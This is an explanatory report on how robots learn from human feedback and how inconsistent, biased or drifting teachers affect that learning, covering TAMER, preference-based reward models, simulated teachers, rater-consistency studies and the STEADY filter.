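# How robots learn from inconsistent or drifting human feedback, and how convergence is judged

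## How a robot learns from a person's feedback

In robot learning from human feedback, a person judges or corrects a robot's behaviour during training, and a learning algorithm uses this feedback to change what the robot does next. Engineers use these methods for tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot easily define it with a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what function of the robot's sensors would measure success.

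*Robot Learning from Feedback*, an encyclopedia entry by Broekens, separates feedback from two other ways of teaching a robot, example and guidance. A person who teaches by example shows the behaviour for the robot to imitate. Guidance comes before the robot acts, such as when someone proposes a turn, and feedback comes after, such as when someone smiles because the robot turned the right way. A push on the robot's arm is hard to classify this way, since it is a response to what the robot just did and also shows what it should have done.

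The person is the weak point in this arrangement, because people contradict themselves, differ from one another and change their minds. The standard mathematics of learning assumes that they do none of this. A robot arm learning to press a button while a person watches shows where that assumption enters.

### States, actions and values

The usual description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapt to human teaching. A state s is the situation at one moment: the angles of the joints, the position of the gripper, whether the button is down. An action a is something the arm can do next, such as lowering the gripper. The policy π gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The reward R(s, a, s′) is a number for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′,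 say 10 when the button goes down and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay, so that a press now counts for more than a press later. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Two functions keep track of this sum. V(s) is the sum the robot can expect from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the sum it can expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy from then on. The advantage is the difference between them:

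A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the gripper is above the button. The arm can press straight down, which earns the 10 immediately and ends the attempt, or swing wide and press at an angle, which earns the same 10 two steps later. With γ = 0.8, Q is 10 for the straight press and 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 for the detour. A policy that picks each half the time has V = 8.2, so the advantage is +1.8 for the straight press and −1.8 for the detour.

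When the arm has improved enough to press straight down nine times in ten, V rises to 9.64. The advantage of the straight press falls to +0.36 and that of the detour to −3.24, although neither movement has changed. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact in one of its proofs. This matters for teaching because MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's praise and blame resemble an advantage more than a reward.

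### The forms of feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions. The dimension that matters most here is whether a judgement stands alone or compares two things.

Binary feedback is a thumbs up or thumbs down that rates the press that just happened on its own. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the person's signal is −1, 0 or 1 and directly replaces the advantage in the learning rule. Approval makes the action more likely in that state, disapproval makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Treating praise as a reward to maximize often goes wrong, because it creates what MacGlashan and colleagues call positive reward cycles. If the person praises every approach to the button and stays silent when the arm retreats,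 the arm can collect more reward by moving back and forth than by pressing the button.

Scalar feedback is a number on a scale, so a teacher can rate a robot's press as acceptable but too hard. The learner typically fits a function that predicts the number. For example, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the predicted human rating by a weight and adds it to the task's own reward.

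To give a preference, the person watches two attempts to press the button and picks the better one. The learner then looks for a reward function that would explain the person's choices. *CueLearner* (2025) gives the usual reason for using comparisons, which is that people find them easier than absolute judgements. Christiano and colleagues made the narrower claim that comparisons are easier in some domains.

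A person corrects the robot physically, by taking hold of the arm on its way to the button and moving it. Bajcsy and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), treated such pushes as evidence of the person's unstated reward function and adjusted its weights as the robot moved. More recent work often turns a correction into a preference. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), joint work with Tesca Fitzgerald, uses 876 corrections from 120 people. It takes each correction to mean that the corrected motion is better than the one the robot had planned, without assuming that it is the best possible. The correction's timing yields further comparisons, on the hypothesis that the person saw the robot's behaviour getting worse until they stepped in. The comparisons based on motion were particularly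 good for working out the person's goal, and those based on timing for forecasting corrections. *OHP-RL* (2026) also treats interventions as preferences, in three manipulation tasks on a physical Franka arm.

### TAMER: predicting the person's rating

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced an early method that still makes a good first example. They called it TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It assumes that the person has some function H(s, a), the rating they would give to action a in state s. The learner builds an estimate of it, Ĥ, by repeating a short loop:

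1. Collect any feedback h that the person has given since the last step, for instance +1 for one key and −1 for another.
2. If h is not zero, subtract the rating that Ĥ predicted from h, and adjust Ĥ to close a fraction of the gap.
3. Read the new state.
4. Compute Ĥ for every available action and take the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the fraction is 0.2, all predictions start at 0, and praise counts as 1 and scolding as −1. Praising the straight press once raises its predicted rating to 0.2. Praising it again adds a fifth of the remaining 0.8, which brings it to 0.36. Scolding the detour once lowers its predicted rating to −0.2, and from then on the arm presses straight down. Both predictions are still far from the ratings the person gave, but they are in the right order, and the arm chooses whichever action has the higher predicted rating.

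The learner skips the update when h is zero because silence is ambiguous. The trainer may have looked away or may have left satisfied. The learner also doesn't add up future ratings. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already considered an action's later effects, so the learner can treat the rating as a label for that action. If the trainer is attentive, the arm doesn't need to try random actions, because repeated negative ratings lower one action's predicted rating below another's, and the arm then tries the other.

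Delay is a harder problem because people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and a robot may have taken several actions by the time they press the key. TAMER spreads the credit over recent steps according to the probability that the person was responding to each one. In one test with steps of about 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the person presses the key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

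Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris by giving it feedback. It cleared an average of about 66 lines in its third game, while the other learners in the comparison had cleared five at most by that point. The best of the other learners eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Human feedback therefore made learning faster but did not lead to better final performance. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent's play any further.

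### Learning a reward model from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues applied learning from preferences to much larger problems by running three processes in parallel. The policy acts and learns to earn more reward from the current reward model. The system picks pairs of clips of the policy's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asks a person to compare them. The system also trains the reward model to fit the person's answers so far.

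The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards summed over each clip. Then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If a clean press totals 3 and a crooked one totals 2, this gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that the person will choose the clean press about 73 times in 100. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, as with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

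Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers people gave more probable. Unexpected answers change it more than expected ones. In this example, a vote for the crooked press moves the predicted gap nearly three times as much as a vote for the clean one (0.73 against 0.27), which is one reason wrong answers are harmful.

The formula allows for contradictory answers, but it predicts that errors are common when two clips are nearly equal and very rare when they are far apart. At a gap of 10, it predicts about one wrong answer in 22,000. Nobody is that careful, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however easy the question. This assumption lowers the predicted probability of 0.73 to about 0.71 and keeps any prediction from rising above 0.95.

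The method takes little of a person's time. The contractors in these experiments typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their work in total.

### A fixed reward and a changeable person

An ordinary reward function R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state, the action and the next state, not on the date or the robot's history. The same action in the same state with the same result earns the same reward on the first day and the hundredth. Old experience therefore stays valid as evidence, averaging over many attempts brings the learner closer to the truth, and the best policy does not change. Engineers sometimes add an extra reward to speed up learning, and a classical guarantee shows that certain additions leave the best policy unchanged. But as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping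 in Reinforcement Learning*, that guarantee covers additions built on a function that stays the same over time.

A person's judgement depends on more than three inputs. Knox and Stone suspected that H was a "moving target", because a trainer would probably expect more for the same praise as the agent improved, but they had not tested the idea. Later evidence supports them. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that evaluators gave similar behaviour different scores at different times, and warns that a model fitted directly to such scores may learn little. Many researchers have modelled teachers who are uncertain or make mistakes, but in the models of this kind that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews, the person's way of behaving is fixed over time.

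Five faults follow from having a person as the judge:

- Noise is unpredictable error, as when the teacher approves one clean press and rejects an identical one a minute later.
- Bias is error that leans the same way each time, such as the tendency to reward more than punish that Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, note among human teachers.
- Disagreement arises between teachers, when one wants the button pressed gently and another wants it pressed fast, and each is perfectly consistent.
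- Policy-dependent feedback varies with how the learner has been behaving, so that a crooked press earns praise if the arm used to miss and a complaint if it used to press cleanly.
- Drift is a lasting change in the teacher's standard, as when someone comes to reject a press that they once accepted and goes on rejecting it whatever the arm has been doing lately.

Noise, bias and drift in a person's feedback need different remedies. Asking the same question many times and averaging the answers reduces noise but doesn't correct bias. If the teacher's standards drift, averaging mixes their old standards with their current ones.

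### Simulated teachers

Much of the research on these faults uses simulated teachers instead of people. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *B-Pref* that testing an algorithm with real people is too slow for quick comparisons, and that nobody can look up a person's true reward function to check how close the robot came to it. A simulated teacher avoids both problems. The researcher writes down a true reward, hides it from the learner, and has a program answer every question according to it. The researcher then uses the same reward to score the finished policy.

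The simplest simulated teacher is the oracle, which always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Since no human always does this, B-Pref adds five imperfect variants and tests them on simulated tasks such as pressing a button with a robot arm.

| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
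| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer, but reversed 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when neither clip shows much of value |
| Equal | Calls it a tie when the two clips are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The myopic teacher multiplies the weight by 0.9 for each step back from the end, so the first step of a ten-step clip counts about 39% as much as the last. Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms of the time with all six teachers. Both did fairly well when the answers were correct and often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. On a hard walking task, the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the oracle.

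*RIME* (2024) reuses these definitions, and *PREDILECT* (2024) also gives its oracle a 10% error rate to imitate human mistakes. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for 10% of answers being random, and B-Pref's mistake teacher reverses 10% of its answers, so the figure looks more like a convention than a measurement.

A larger gap is that the true reward behind every teacher in the table stays fixed throughout training, so it always ranks any two clips in the same order. Tests with these teachers therefore cannot show what happens when a person comes to prefer the press they used to rank lower, whether through drift or because of how the arm has been behaving. Even for simpler faults, simulated teachers are an imperfect substitute for people. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compared simulated and human preferences. Its new method performed best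 on average with both, but one of the rival methods did significantly worse with simulated preferences than with human ones.

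## Feedback that contradicts itself: what it is and how much there is

Researchers often give simulated teachers a 10% error rate. Measured rates for real people range from about 5% to about 75%, mostly because researchers define errors differently. They can compare a person's rating with that person's earlier rating, someone else's rating, or an independent measure of the robot's performance.

### Four things called inconsistency

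"Inconsistency" can mean a person's steady bias, disagreement between people, one person judging the same behaviour differently on two occasions, or a judgement that departs from a task standard, such as a sensor reading of whether a button was pressed. Self-agreement is the share of cases in which a person judges the same behaviour the same way twice, so it can't detect a steady bias or a departure from the standard.

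Suppose a press deserves 6 out of 10 by the task's standard. Three teachers each rate a recording of it four times, without knowing it is the same recording.

| Teacher | Ratings | Average | Lean | Average size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| Ben | 4, 8, 5, 7 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chloe | 2, 3, 2, 5 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

Ana repeats her scores perfectly, but they are always wrong, while Ben never gives the same score twice. Ben's average is exactly right, and each of his ratings is closer to the correct score than Ana's. A researcher who screened teachers only by self-agreement would keep Ana and drop Ben.

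How much harm Ana's lean does depends on how the learner uses her scores. If she adds two points to every press, the presses stay in the right order, and the lean cancels out when she compares two of them. The lean causes trouble when the learner needs a cutoff between good and bad. If the cutoff is 5, Ana approves of a press that deserves a 4, because she gives it a 6. A lean towards one sort of behaviour, such as fast presses, is worse because it changes the order too.

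Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write a similar breakdown as a sum. In their model, the judgement that person i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μ is the right answer, β is error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ is the person's steady tendency, and σ is passing noise, such as from tiredness or distraction. A clip filmed from a bad angle would have a large β. Even careful teachers would get it wrong, possibly all in the same way, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. For tasks with no single right answer, the model adds a term for each person's own stable view of the item.

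Chew and colleagues tried the model on a language task in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and reviewed the judgements two months later. When errors were judged against the group's consensus, they varied more with the item than with the person (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). The researchers then counted as errors only the judgements that people later rejected as their own mistakes, and these varied far more with the person (1.19) than with the item (0.05). Four people are too few to say much about people in general, but the reversal shows that the main source of error can depend on how errors are defined.

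### Error against a task standard

Human annotators in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels. Simulated errors at those rates had little effect on learning in most games, but significantly impaired it in one hard game, Montezuma's Revenge.

Videos of robots contain more details that people can miss. Two annotators in *RoboGrade* (2026) compared 200 pairs of robot executions and agreed on 88% of them. A manual review of cases where the annotators disagreed with an automatic score found that they sometimes overlooked a brief retry or a harmful event. Pooling ratings from more people can reduce the effect of such lapses if different people miss different things. In *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people rated 800 robot videos from 1 to 5. The correlation for a single rater was 0.821, while the pooled ratings had a reliability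 of 0.959, where 1 would mean no random error. The researchers calculated that a ninth rater would raise the reliability by only 0.003.

High reliability doesn't rule out an error that all the raters share. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), people rated an assistive robot arm's performance higher than the benchmark did, because from the camera's distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool had touched its target. They rated simulated humanoids lower than the benchmark did, but in that case the benchmark seems to be wrong, because it rewards upright, forward-moving behaviour that the raters did not regard as walking or crawling. A gap between human ratings and a benchmark therefore doesn't show which is wrong.

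The raters' confidence in their ratings helped only a little in finding the bad ones. High-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 overall, but low-confidence ratings were no worse than medium-confidence ones.

### Is disagreement between people an error?

Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, asked people to score robots moving through rooms. Every survey had 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice. Of the 34 raters who answered all of these, eight had very low self-consistency and six differed too much from the group's average. The researchers kept 22 raters, so two must have failed both checks, and four were excluded only because they disagreed with the others.

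In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) treat differences between people as real preferences and count only unstable answers by the same person as noise, so they would have kept those four. They showed ten people the same 1,800 scenes and asked which of five acceptable actions they would like a robot to take. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) defends a similar position for language data, and uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right.

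Which approach is better depends on whether the question has a single right answer. Whether a button went down does, so a person who keeps getting it wrong is an unreliable source. There may be several right answers to how close a robot should pass to someone, in which case dropping the minority's answers makes the dataset more consistent but produces a robot that suits fewer people.

Zhang and colleagues repeated 20 scenes and weighted each person by the share of their choices that stayed the same. Participants chose 2.24 of the five actions on average. Even someone who picked actions at random at that rate would repeat about half of their decisions and earn about half of the full weight. Other methods estimate each teacher's reliability as the robot learns.

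### The same hundred clips, twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, directly measured how well people's feedback to a robot agreed with their own earlier feedback. They recruited 90 online workers to rate three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Each clip showed one movement, and 100 clips in sequence made up six attempts, three of them successful. The workers then rated the same 100 clips again without being told they were repeats. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

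Half of the workers clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. The task was easy to understand. The clips were recordings, so the robot's performance was the same in both sessions, and any change in the ratings had to come from the worker.

People who gave binary feedback repeated their judgement 76.3% of the time. People who gave scores (scalar feedback) repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, but 58.2% of their second scores were within one point of the first and 77.7% were within two. When scores within two points counted as a match, the difference from binary feedback was no longer statistically significant. Yu and colleagues concluded that scalar feedback is about as consistent as binary feedback if small mismatches don't count.

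A wider tolerance makes it easier for raters to agree by chance. Suppose raters pick answers at random, with every answer equally likely. Two binary answers then match half the time. Two scores from 0 to 10 can form 121 pairs, of which 11 match exactly, 31 differ by at most one point and 49 by at most two. The last two columns of the table below are this report's calculations, not results from Yu and colleagues. The final column shows how far the real raters' agreement was above chance, as a share of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

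| Feedback | Measured self-agreement | Random rater | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| Score, exact match | 25.2% | about 9% | 18% |
| Score, within one point | 58.2% | about 26% | 44% |
| Score, within two points | 77.7% | about 40% | 63% |

Against this baseline the claim holds up, and at two points the scores do better. But the baseline is lenient because it assumes that people spread their answers evenly, which real people don't. Someone who picks at random among 6, 7 and 8 will always agree with themselves within two points, and someone who clicks "good" at random 80% of the time will agree with themselves 68% of the time. A fairer test would calculate chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer, as Cohen's kappa does. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues used a weighted form of this statistic to screen their raters.

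A drawback of the tolerance is that it counts a 4 and a 6 as the same answer, although they fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. A learner can therefore treat a score only as approximate.

People also give inconsistent feedback when they compare options, at least outside robotics. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had called one answer much better.

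### Changes between sessions and between people

Yu and colleagues also compared each rater's average feedback in the two sessions, because self-agreement doesn't show whether a person's mismatches cancel out or all go in one direction. The average changed by more than 0.5 points on the 0–10 scale, or by more than 0.05 for binary feedback, for 74 of the 90 people. It rose for 48 and fell for 26. Yu and colleagues suggest that raters may have come to expect the robot to do well on such a simple task.

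After correction for the number of tests, 15 of the 45 binary raters and 27 of the 45 scalar raters gave significantly different feedback in the second session. The scale may explain part of the difference between the groups, since a slightly more generous rater can raise a score from 6 to 7 but can't make a "good" slightly better. The statistical test also compares the overall distribution of ratings rather than individual clips, so a rater who changed ten "good" ratings to "bad" and ten "bad" ratings to "good" would appear unchanged. Because each clip appeared only twice, the study can't separate a lasting change of standard, which later sections discuss, from a passing mood.

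The raters differed from one another even more. On average, a binary rater's feedback differed significantly from that of 58.1% of the others in the group, and a scalar rater's from that of 84.4%. Yu and colleagues think these differences partly explain why learning from several people at once is hard, but could also let a robot tell its teachers apart.

As far as the study could detect, none of this made scores less useful as a teaching signal. Yu and colleagues checked how well binary and scalar feedback tracked three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate, including the advantage, and found no significant difference on any of them.

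### The STEADY filter

If scores carry useful information but people use the scale differently, one remedy is to clean the scores before the robot learns from them. Yu and colleagues built a filter for this called STEADY, for Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics. It turns each score into a positive or negative label with a weight:

1. Take the person's first 20 scores. Put those above their average in a positive pile and the rest in a negative pile.
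2. When a new score arrives, try it in each pile and measure how far apart the piles are. Leave it in the pile that keeps them further apart, and label it positive or negative accordingly.
3. Give the label a weight that depends on where the score lies within its pile.
4. If the score lies within three standard deviations of the centre of both piles, they overlap too much. Move the lowest positive score to the negative pile and the highest negative score to the positive pile, unless the new score is itself the lowest or highest.
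5. Multiply the label by the weight and pass the result to the learning algorithm.

The second step uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one pile into the other. Suppose a teacher's positive pile holds 8 and 9, the negative pile holds 3 and 4, and the next score is a 7. Putting it in the positive pile leaves the piles 4.5 points apart, and putting it in the negative pile leaves them 3.8 apart, so the 7 counts as praise. A more generous teacher has 9 and 10 in the positive pile and 5 and 6 in the negative. For that teacher, the distance is 3.2 if the 7 goes in the positive pile and 3.5 if it goes in the negative, so the same score counts as criticism. In this way the filter accounts for teachers who consistently score high or low.

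In the third step, a score gets a weight of 1 + A + B if it lies on the side of its pile's centre away from the other pile, and 1 − A + B if it lies on the nearer side. A is the share of the pile that lies between the two piles' centres, and B is the share between the pile's own centre and the score. If a teacher's praise centres on 8, a 10 gets more weight than a 7. Oddly, a borderline 6 in the positive pile also gets slightly more weight than a 7, because B in the published formula grows with distance in both directions.

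To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER learner on each person's recorded feedback and ran every learner ten times on the real robot. A run could earn between −50 and 14 points. Learners trained on scores filtered by STEADY earned 4.22 points more on average than those trained on binary feedback, and 5.12 more than those trained on raw scores with 5 subtracted. STEADY also beat two simpler filters, a fixed cut at 5 by 4.99 points and a moving average of 20 scores by 6.07.

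These differences imply that raw scores did slightly worse than binary feedback, so the gain came from the filter, not the scale. The comparison between filtered and raw scores is also better controlled, because both used ratings from the same 45 people, while the binary feedback came from 45 others. The main limitation is that the feedback was recorded in one session of about half an hour, and no teacher saw the robot improve or had a chance to react to it.

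### Steady teachers with different rules

STEADY adjusts for how a person uses the scale, but it can't adjust for what the person is scoring, which also varies. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The player looks for three cards that fit together in number, shape, colour and filling. People can sensibly give partial credit for a wrong choice by counting either how many of the three cards belong to the solution or how many of the four features satisfy the rules.

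The researchers fitted a simple formula with these two counts to each person's scores. It explained 84% of the variation on average, so most people followed a fairly steady rule. But the rules differed between people, with nine giving significant weight only to the cards, seven only to the features, and 20 to both.

Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's formula to score ten million simulated boards and trained a separate network on each set of scores. The worst network solved 3.2% of new boards and the best solved all of them. Each formula always gives the same score to the same choice, so noise can't explain this gap. People who knew machine learning, AI or the game well did not produce significantly better networks. A teacher with the right goal who consistently applies a sensible rule can still teach a particular algorithm badly.

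### Five numbers for describing a teacher

To test an algorithm against such variety in simulation, engineers need a way to model it. *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) reviews 18 papers on robot learning, 13 of which used simulated teachers. In 11 of the 18, the researchers acknowledged that people behave differently from simulated teachers, but each paper dealt with only one or two of the differences. Huang and colleagues combined five such differences in one model of binary feedback.

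The model gives each of the robot's N actions a net feedback of +1, −1 or 0, based on the majority of the person's presses between the start of the action and one second after its end. The standard for judging this feedback is a fully trained policy, which ranks the possible actions in each situation. The rank r is 1 for the best action, 0 for the worst and evenly spaced in between.

| Attribute | Formula |
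|---|---|
| Frequency | actions with non-zero feedback / N |
| Delay | average time from the start of the latest action to the feedback |
| Strictness | ½ × (average r of praised actions + average of 1 − r for criticized actions) |
| Bias | ½ + ½ × (praised actions / N − optimal actions / N) |
| Accuracy | actions with correct feedback / N |

Feedback is correct if it praises an optimal action or criticizes a suboptimal one. Suppose a robot takes ten actions, four of them optimal. The teacher praises those four and two others, criticizes two more and ignores the last two. The feedback then has a frequency of 0.8, an accuracy of 0.6 and a bias of 0.6, where a bias of 0.5 would mean no lean toward praise or criticism. Silence counts as a mistake in the accuracy score, so a teacher who responds to half of the actions scores only 0.5 even if every response is correct.

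The strictness formula can give a strict teacher and a lenient one the same score. Take five actions that the robot performs equally often, with r at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A strict teacher who praises only the best action scores ½ × (1 + 0.625), or about 0.81. A lenient teacher who praises all but the worst scores ½ × (0.625 + 1), which is also about 0.81. In this case the formula measures how well praise and criticism separate better actions from worse ones, not how good an action must be before the teacher praises it.

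### What each attribute does to learning

Huang and colleagues first changed one attribute at a time in a simulated teacher. The learner combined TAMER with an ordinary reward-based method and had to drive a taxi around a small grid to pick up and drop off a passenger. They ran each setting five times, with 2,000 episodes per run. The formula's problem does not affect the strictness test, because in that test the researchers directly controlled which ranks of action the teacher would accept.

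Less frequent, delayed or less accurate feedback slowed learning. Leniency did more damage, and the learner did worse as the teacher accepted more low-ranked actions, until it could not learn the task at all. A biased teacher in the simulation skipped some of its criticism or some of its praise. This had surprisingly little effect, and only a teacher that never criticized held the learner back significantly. The researchers suspect that the small grid and long training hid the effect of bias, which varied much more in the first 250 episodes. A robot taught by a person for half an hour is probably closer to those early episodes.

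### What people know about their own feedback

In the second experiment, 22 people watched a robot arm try to lower a cup over a small ball-shaped robot, and pressed one button for good actions and another for bad ones. They then used sliders to make a simulated teacher behave the way they believed they had.

None of the participants resembled the perfect teacher that many simulations assume. About half did not respond to every action, and 90% leaned slightly towards praise. Seven set their own delay to about a hundredth of a second, although Huang and colleagues found that everyone needed time to take in the robot's movement before responding. Eight rated their accuracy at 99% or more.

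The participants were good at judging their own bias. The value they chose correlated significantly with the value in their actual feedback (0.634). The correlations for accuracy (0.332), delay (−0.154) and strictness (−0.011) were not significant. The researchers did not test frequency because the slider did not go low enough for some participants.

Two of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. With 22 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be significant, so people may have some sense of their accuracy that the study was too small to confirm. The strictness result may reflect the formula more than the participants, since someone who correctly reported being lenient could still get a high strictness value. For now, teachers' self-reports look useful for setting a simulated teacher's bias but unreliable for setting its other parameters.

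The model also gives each person one fixed value per attribute. Huang and colleagues state that it covers differences between people, not changes within one person, although their interviews found such a change. One participant tolerated wrong catches at first to let the robot explore, then criticized them more once it had improved, so a single strictness value would average the two phases and match neither.

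## Feedback that depends on how the learner is behaving

The participant who tolerated wrong catches early and criticized them later was giving policy-dependent feedback, which varies with how the robot has been behaving. A learner that assumes a fixed rating for each action can't distinguish this feedback from careless feedback. If a crooked press is rated +1 while the arm usually misses and −1 once it usually presses cleanly, TAMER fits a single number to both scores, which ends up somewhere between them.

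The teacher may have been consistent. If the teacher compares each press with the learner's usual press, the right score for the same press changes as the learner improves. The changing scores in Pref-GUIDE could come from this or from drift.

### The virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge this way. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. Workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

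The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path. The dogs followed a script and did not learn from the ratings. Each dog walked to the goal three times, matching its label on the first two walks and behaving like an alright dog on the third. The researchers compared ratings of the first step of the third walk, which was the same for every worker.

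| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings varied a lot between individuals, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points.

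This is good evidence that a learner's history can change feedback from positive to negative, but weaker evidence about why. The workers had heard a description of the dog as well as watched it, so the description alone may have shaped their expectations. The experiment also measured only one step, so it can't show how a teacher's judgements develop over long training.

The script creates a further problem in the alright group. These workers had already rated the same step twice when they saw the dog take it again, and some may have punished the dog harder because it seemed to be ignoring them. That might explain why the average rating was −18.3. If feedback were an advantage, the rating should have been zero, because a dog that always takes the long route is doing exactly as well as usual when it sets off that way again.

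In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran a related test without describing the players to the raters. Across six trials, 900 online workers each watched two videos of a program playing an Atari game and rated each performance from 1 to 5. Some saw a weak player before a moderate one, and others saw a strong player first. In all three games tested, people rated the moderate player higher after a weak player and lower after a strong one, compared with people who saw a moderate player first.

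The effect was less clear in some variations. When the game's score was visible, watching a strong player first no longer made a significant difference, although watching a weak one did. When the moderate player came from a later stage of training, neither effect was significant. The researchers suspect that people could hardly tell that player from the strong one.

Psychologists call this a contrast effect. Ramesh and colleagues treat it as a bias and cite examples from sports judging to speed dating, while MacGlashan and colleagues regard similar behaviour as a useful teaching strategy. Both views can be right, because the harm depends on how the learner interprets the feedback.

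Ramesh and colleagues simulated the harm by training a standard reinforcement learner on game rewards that shrank as its best score rose. When the rewards shrank with every new record, performance usually collapsed. In Breakout, the average score fell from 24.2 to 4.4 or 0.3, depending on how steeply the rewards shrank. But a single gentle reduction halfway through training gave a higher average score than the original rewards in all four games. The learner treated the shrinking numbers as ordinary rewards, so the simulation doesn't show how an algorithm designed for policy-dependent feedback would perform.

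### Why teachers give less feedback over time

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an early case of feedback tapering off. The program, Cobot, joined conversations in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Between May and October 2000, 254 users rewarded or punished it 3,171 times for actions such as introducing people or starting a word game. Its average reward fell during those months, which would normally be a sign of failure.

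Yet Cobot had learned what its most dedicated trainers wanted. One user, who gave feedback on 594 of its actions, liked a word game called a roll call, and Cobot's policy for that user came to choose it 99% of the time. The same user gave feedback less often as the experiment went on. Isbell and colleagues concluded that satisfied users stop bothering to reward correct behaviour. They also thought users got bored with things they had once enjoyed, so average reward was a poor measure of what Cobot had learned.

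Later researchers saw similar declines. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trainers in all four groups gave much less feedback after the early part of training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues trained an agent in the video game Minecraft, and by the end of one task the trainers had almost stopped giving feedback.

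Fatigue and satisfaction both predict this pattern because the learner usually improves as the teacher tires. A teacher who is quiet after half an hour may be tired, or the robot may now be doing what they want. Silence is a reasonable sign that learning is finished only in the second case. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) simulates the first kind of silence with a trainer who leaves at a set time, whether or not the agent has finished learning. Earlier algorithms learned less well with this trainer.

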